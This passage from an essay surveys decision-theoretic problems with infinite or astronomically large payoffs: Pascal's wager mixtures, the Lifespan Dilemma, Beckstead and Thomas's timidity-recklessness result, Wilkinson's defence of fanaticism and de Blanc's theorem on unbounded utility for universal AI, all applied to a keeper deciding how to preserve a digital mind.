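Hájek, building on work by Jeffrey and Duff, replies that this doesn't follow even if all the premises are true. Someone could toss a coin and believe only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is still infinity, so the coin toss has the same expected value as believing outright. So does believing only if a lottery ticket wins. Even a person who ignores the question and goes for a beer has some chance of ending up a believer, so going for a beer also has infinite expected value, and every action ties with every other.

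A keeper faces the same problem, because even deleting every known copy of a mind has infinite expected value if there is any chance that a forgotten copy will last forever. Hájek concludes that there must be something wrong with either decision theory or this simple way of putting infinity into it.

He requires that a repair keep the infinite reward above every finite one and make a smaller chance of it worth less. The surreal numbers, a system that includes infinite numbers of different sizes, can meet both requirements. If lasting forever is worth an infinite number ω, a 90% chance is worth 0.9ω and a one-in-a-million chance is worth 0.000001ω, which is smaller but still larger than any finite number. *Taking Stock of Infinite Value* (Bartha, 2007) instead uses relative utilities, which compare outcomes with each other without giving each one an absolute size.

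These repairs restore the ranking of the two chances, but they still place a one-in-a-million chance of lasting forever above any finite life. They also don't show that the keeper should pursue endless life for this particular mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* points out that Pascal's God need not be the only source of infinite reward, since a machine that produced endless pleasure would also provide it. If such a machine were more likely to work than the archive, the same reasoning would favour spending the archive's budget on the machine.

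### A series of good trades

Very long finite lives raise much the same problem. *Introduction to Expected Value Fanaticism* describes a potion that almost certainly kills the drinker but has a one-in-a-billion chance of giving them a happy life of a trillion years. The expected lifespan is 1,000 years, so anyone who values each year equally and has less than that left should drink it.

Most people would refuse. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Lifespan Dilemma" (2009) shows why it is hard to refuse consistently. He based it on an argument by Wei Dai, according to the wiki entry *Lifespan Dilemma* by steven0461 and Yudkowsky.

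Someone starts with an 80% chance of living 10^(10^10) years and a 20% chance of dying within the hour. They can make a trade that multiplies their chance of the long life by 0.999999 and extends that life from L years to 10^L years. The chance falls only to 79.99992%, and the old lifespan is a negligible fraction of the new one. The trade looks excellent, and so does the next one on the same terms.

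| Trades accepted | Chance of the long life |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 100,000 | 72% |
| 1 million | 29% |
| 10 million | 1 in 27,500 |
| About 2.3 billion | About 1 in 10^1000 |

After 2.3 billion good trades, the person is practically certain to die within the hour. Assuming that value rises only with the logarithm of lifespan doesn't avoid this result, since the first trade alone raises the logarithm from 10^10 to 10^(10^10). Anyone who would rather keep the original 80% chance of survival has to refuse one of the trades, even though each lowers that chance only slightly and offers an enormous gain in lifespan.

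In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) prove that the conflict is general. In their version, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

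They show that any theory of how to value such gambles must have at least one of these properties:

- **Timidity:** it sometimes allows a person to turn down an arbitrarily large increase in a payoff to avoid a tiny fall in its probability.
- **Recklessness:** it recommends giving up any certain payoff, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough one.
- **Non-transitivity:** it can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

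If a theory is not timid, some larger payoff always makes up for a slight fall in probability. A finite series of such trades can lower the probability from certainty to any positive level. If the theory is also transitive, the last gamble must be better than the certain payoff, so the theory is reckless. Someone who maximises expected value is reckless if the value of finite payoffs has no upper limit, and timid if it has one.

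Beckstead and Thomas use a gamble with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives to make timidity harder to accept. Suppose a timid theory ranks this gamble at least as high as a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives, however large. Changing the gamble to a 9.9% chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 0.1% chance of saving 999 is surely an improvement, because the likelier payoff is ten times larger and the other is only one life smaller. After 1,000 such changes, the gamble has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 lives and saves nobody otherwise. The timid theory ranks this no higher than the original gamble, so it implies that at least one of the 1,000 changes was not an improvement.

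Recklessness has a different odd consequence. The earlier record whose possible lifespan doubles each time its probability halves has an infinite expected lifespan. If years have equal value, its prospect is therefore better than every lifespan that could result from it. Suppose two minds have independent prospects of this kind. Whatever lifespan one of them turned out to have, it would do better to exchange it for the other's unknown lifespan, even though the two prospects were identical at the start.

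### The case for following small probabilities

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that we should accept recklessness, at least in moral decisions. Its main example, "Dyson's Wager", concerns a donor with $2,000. Giving it to a charity that distributes bednets would certainly save one person from dying of malaria. Giving it to speculative research might, with a probability of perhaps one in 10^100, lead to a way of running human minds on positronium, a form of matter that Wilkinson expects to be common in the far future. Infinitely many happy lives would follow. The research has the higher expected value, although it will almost certainly achieve nothing.

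Wilkinson defines fanaticism as the claim that, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, some finite value V is large enough that a chance ε of V is better than v for certain. His simplest argument for it is a series of trades like the devil's, but he admits that someone could reject one of the trades without giving up much.

He puts more weight on scale independence, the principle that if one gamble is at least as good as another, it stays so when all the payoffs in both are multiplied by the same positive number. A person who rejects fanaticism must either give up this principle or let tiny differences between gambles change their ranking in absurd ways. Suppose a life of L years has a value of 1 − e^(−L/1000), which can never exceed 1. A 90% chance of two years is then worth 0.0018, which is better than one year for certain, worth 0.0010. Multiplying both lifespans by 10,000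 reverses the ranking, because 10,000 years for certain is worth 0.99995 and a 90% chance of 20,000 years is worth only 0.9.

According to Wilkinson, opponents of fanaticism must also let their choices depend on remote events they cannot affect, such as how well life went in ancient Egypt. Some must even decline to adopt a ranking of two options that they already know they would accept if they learned more.

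He gives little weight to the intuition that fanaticism is absurd, because people reason badly about small probabilities. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a false-positive rate of one in 100 as when the rate was one in a million.

Wilkinson's defence applies better to someone deciding how to protect many minds than to one mind deciding how much to risk for a longer life. The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that long-shot bets pay off on average only over an enormous number of repetitions, more than anyone lives long enough to make. Wilkinson finds this objection reasonable when people choose for themselves, but less convincing in ethics, where many people's decisions together determine how well the world goes. He also chose an example with many lives because some people believe that a single life can contribute only a limited amount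 of value.

### When expected utility stops working

All these gambles have stated probabilities. An agent that considers every computable hypothesis has a worse problem, which de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, describes. The agent and its environment take turns, with the agent choosing an action and the environment returning a perception. His theorem assumes the following:

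- The agent gives positive probability to every computable environment, meaning every rule that a program could use to return a perception after any finite sequence of actions.
- A single program can take the description of any computable environment and calculate a positive number that is no larger than the probability the agent gives it.
- Utility is a real number that depends only on the agent's infinite sequence of perceptions.
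- Utility is "computably unbounded from above" among the sequences that begin with what the agent has perceived so far. This means that some program can examine a finite opening stretch of perceptions and, whenever it gives an answer, state a whole number that utility will not fall below however the sequence continues. These guaranteed minimums must have no upper limit.

Under these conditions, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If utility is instead computably unbounded from below, the expected utility is minus infinity or undefined. If utility is computably unbounded in both directions, the expected utility is undefined. In his abstract, de Blanc claims that it is undefined for any unbounded utility function, which is stronger than what he proves.

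De Blanc's proof uses environments whose utility grows faster than their probability shrinks. If all programs are numbered, B(n) is the largest number that any of the first n produces. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. For each program that produces a number, de Blanc constructs an environment that repeats everything the agent has perceived so far and then guarantees at least as much utility as that number, whatever the agent does. The second condition puts a computable lower bound on the probabilities of these environments. B exceeds the reciprocal of this bound infinitely often, so infinitely many environments each add at least 1 to the expected utility.

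The theorem applies even to a mind that values long life but gives no special value to endless life. Suppose its utility is the number of steps before it perceives a permanent shutdown signal, and an endless life counts as zero. The theorem's conditions hold because perceiving the signal at step L guarantees a utility of L, and L has no upper limit. Since this utility is never negative, its expected value is infinite for every policy, and the mind can't use it to choose between policies. If the mind instead counted happy steps as positive and miserable ones as negative, with no limit on either, its expected utility would be undefined.

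De Blanc suggests several ways to avoid this problem. Utility could depend on the world instead of on perceptions, but his argument might extend to some of those functions too. An uncomputable utility function can work, but an agent could not calculate it. The agent could also consider fewer environments, at the risk of giving zero probability to the real one. He thinks a bounded utility function may be simplest, because its expected value always exists. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) shows that, in a similar setting, a computable utility function must be bounded for its expected value to converge.

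Even bounded utility does not guarantee a best plan. Without a hazard, the earlier stopping problem has bounded rewards but no best time to stop, and Wyeth and Hutter give a similar example. They therefore also require utility to be continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future can change it only slightly.

### What each way out costs

The table applies six rules to two choices. One is between a 90% chance and a one-in-a-million chance of lasting forever. The other is between 10,000 years for certain and a one-in-a-million chance of lasting forever. Anyone who loses a gamble gets nothing.

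| Rule | 90% or one in a million? | 10,000 years or one in a million? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected years | Tie | One in a million |
| Bounded value, 1 − e^(−L/1000) | 90% | 10,000 years |
| Discount of 1% a year | 90% | 10,000 years |
| Ignore chances below 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 10,000 years |
| Maximise the chance of lasting forever | 90% | One in a million |
| Compare totals up to T as T grows | 90% | One in a million |

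**Bounded value** gives 10,000 certain years a value of 0.99995 and the one-in-a-million chance a value of 0.000001, so the certain years are worth almost a million times as much. The drawback is extreme caution once a life is already long, since the formula ranks 10,000 certain years above even a 99.99% chance of lasting forever.

The result depends on the number 1,000 in the formula, which someone has to choose. If it were a trillion, 10,000 years would be worth only 0.00000001, and the one-in-a-million chance would be worth 100 times as much. The two options are worth the same when the number is about ten billion.

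If the formula covers a whole life, the value of future years also depends on the past. A mind that has already lived 10,000 years can gain at most 0.000045 from all future years. If it has lost its early memories, it therefore can't tell how much another year is worth. Bounds are even harder to accept for suffering. A lower bound would make the ten-thousandth year of misery matter much less than the first, and Beckstead and Thomas doubt that additional years of a bad life become less bad.

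A keeper who is unsure whether value has a limit can't solve this by compromising between moral theories. Beckstead and Thomas show that if the keeper ranks options by expected utility and follows its theories wherever they agree, its utility must be a weighted sum of the utilities in every theory it gives any credence to. If one of these has no upper limit, neither does the sum, so any credence in a reckless theory makes the keeper reckless. The keeper can avoid this by acting only on the theory it finds most credible, but then it ignores its uncertainty about which theory is right.

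If S(t) levels off above zero, discounting for the risk of loss eventually stops reducing the weight on later years, so the keeper has to discount time itself as well. At a discount rate of 1% a year, lasting forever is worth about 100 years at full weight, and a one-in-a-million chance of it is worth about an hour. But at that rate, a good year for one mind today outweighs a good year for each of 20,000 minds a thousand years from now, even if those minds are certain to exist.

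The effect of ignoring tiny probabilities depends on how finely someone divides the outcomes. If a mind is equally likely to be lost on any of the next billion days, each exact lifespan has a one-in-a-billion chance, and the keeper would ignore all of them. Beckstead and Thomas fix the rule by grouping outcomes. The keeper sets aside a long lifespan if the mind's chance of lasting at least that long is below a threshold, and a short one if its chance of lasting no longer than that is below the threshold. The keeper then uses these extremes only to break ties.

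The repaired rule still depends too heavily on the threshold. If the threshold is one in 100,000, a chance slightly above it counts in full and a chance slightly below it counts for almost nothing. The keeper would disregard the worked estimate's low figure for lasting forever, two in 100 million, but under the central figure endless life would again have infinite value. Whether endless life counts for nothing or outweighs everything else would therefore depend on four uncertain inputs.

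George Schlesinger proposed **maximising the chance of lasting forever** as a tie-breaker for Pascal's wager. This rule prefers a 90% chance of lasting forever to a one-in-a-million chance, but it ignores the value of finite outcomes. Suppose one plan gives a mind a 10.001% chance of lasting forever and otherwise deletes it tomorrow. Another gives it a 10% chance of lasting forever and otherwise a million good years. The rule selects the first plan, giving up a 90% chance of a million good years for an extra one-in-100,000 chance of lasting forever. It also can't rank two plans that give no chance of lasting forever.

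**Comparing totals up to T** means calculating the expected years of life under each plan up to date T, then choosing the plan that is ahead at every sufficiently late date. Suppose the probability of survival levels off at 10% under one plan and 9% under another. Both plans have infinite expected lifespans, but after the probabilities level off, the first adds 0.1 expected years each year and the second adds 0.09. Even if the 9% plan is safer early on and builds a lead of 1,000 expected years, the 10% plan overtakes it after about 100,000 years and stays ahead.

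This rule can also rank plans with no chance of lasting forever. Under Sozou's curve, it favours a lower k. But when two curves level off at different heights, the rule always favours the higher one, just as maximising the chance of lasting forever would. It too ranks immediate deletion above the million good years, because the plan with the extra chance moves ahead after about 90 billion years. The one-in-a-million chance overtakes 10,000 certain years after ten billion years.

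The ranking can also depend on whether the keeper compares minds by calendar date or by years of experience. Suppose one mind has a 10% chance of running forever at normal speed, and another has a 6% chance of running forever at double speed. After T calendar years, the faster mind has an expected total of about 0.12T years of experience, and the slower one has 0.10T. If the keeper instead counts only the first T years of each mind's experience, the faster mind has 0.06T and the slower one still has 0.10T. Some plans have no ranking. For example, if two minds take turns running, and each turn is ten times as long as the one before, which mind has more total experience will keep changing forever.

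### Which choices depend on the chance of lasting forever

We can judge some improvements without estimating that chance. If every year of the mind's life is good, and a change raises S(t) at every date and has no drawbacks, none of these rules ranks the change as worse. Fixing a broken repair system is probably an example.

Whether an improvement is worth a sacrifice depends on how the keeper values long lives. Under the bounded formula above, everything after year 10,000 is worth at most 0.000045. If survival up to that date stays the same, raising the chance of lasting forever from zero to 5% adds less than 0.000003 to a plan's value. The keeper can then settle almost every question using estimates for the first 10,000 years.

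A small chance of lasting forever matters a great deal if value has no limit and the keeper doesn't discount time. Suppose the same money could either add 50 years to a mind's expected lifespan through better handovers or raise its chance of lasting forever by one in a billion through research. Under the growing-total comparison, the research is worth more after 50 billion years, but under the bounded formula, the handovers are worth tens of millions of times more than the research. A keeper with no limit on value would also need to know whether the research raises the chance by one in a billion or slightly lowers it, and no available evidence could show that.

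Beckstead and Thomas think the two approaches may often recommend the same actions today. A civilisation that survives and flourishes does well by finite standards and is also more likely to find a way to last forever, if there is one. But the reasons would be strange. The main argument against smoking would be that it lowers the chance of living until someone discovers how to provide infinite value, and lung cancer would be a minor consideration.

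Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are almost sure that infinite value is impossible. They can spend their resources on an excellent but finite society, or on more research into infinite value. If any chance of infinite value outweighs everything finite, they will spend nearly everything on the research and continue until they are completely certain that it can't succeed, which may never happen. A mind with a finite store of energy in an accelerating universe would face the same choice between using the energy to live and searching for a way around the limit.
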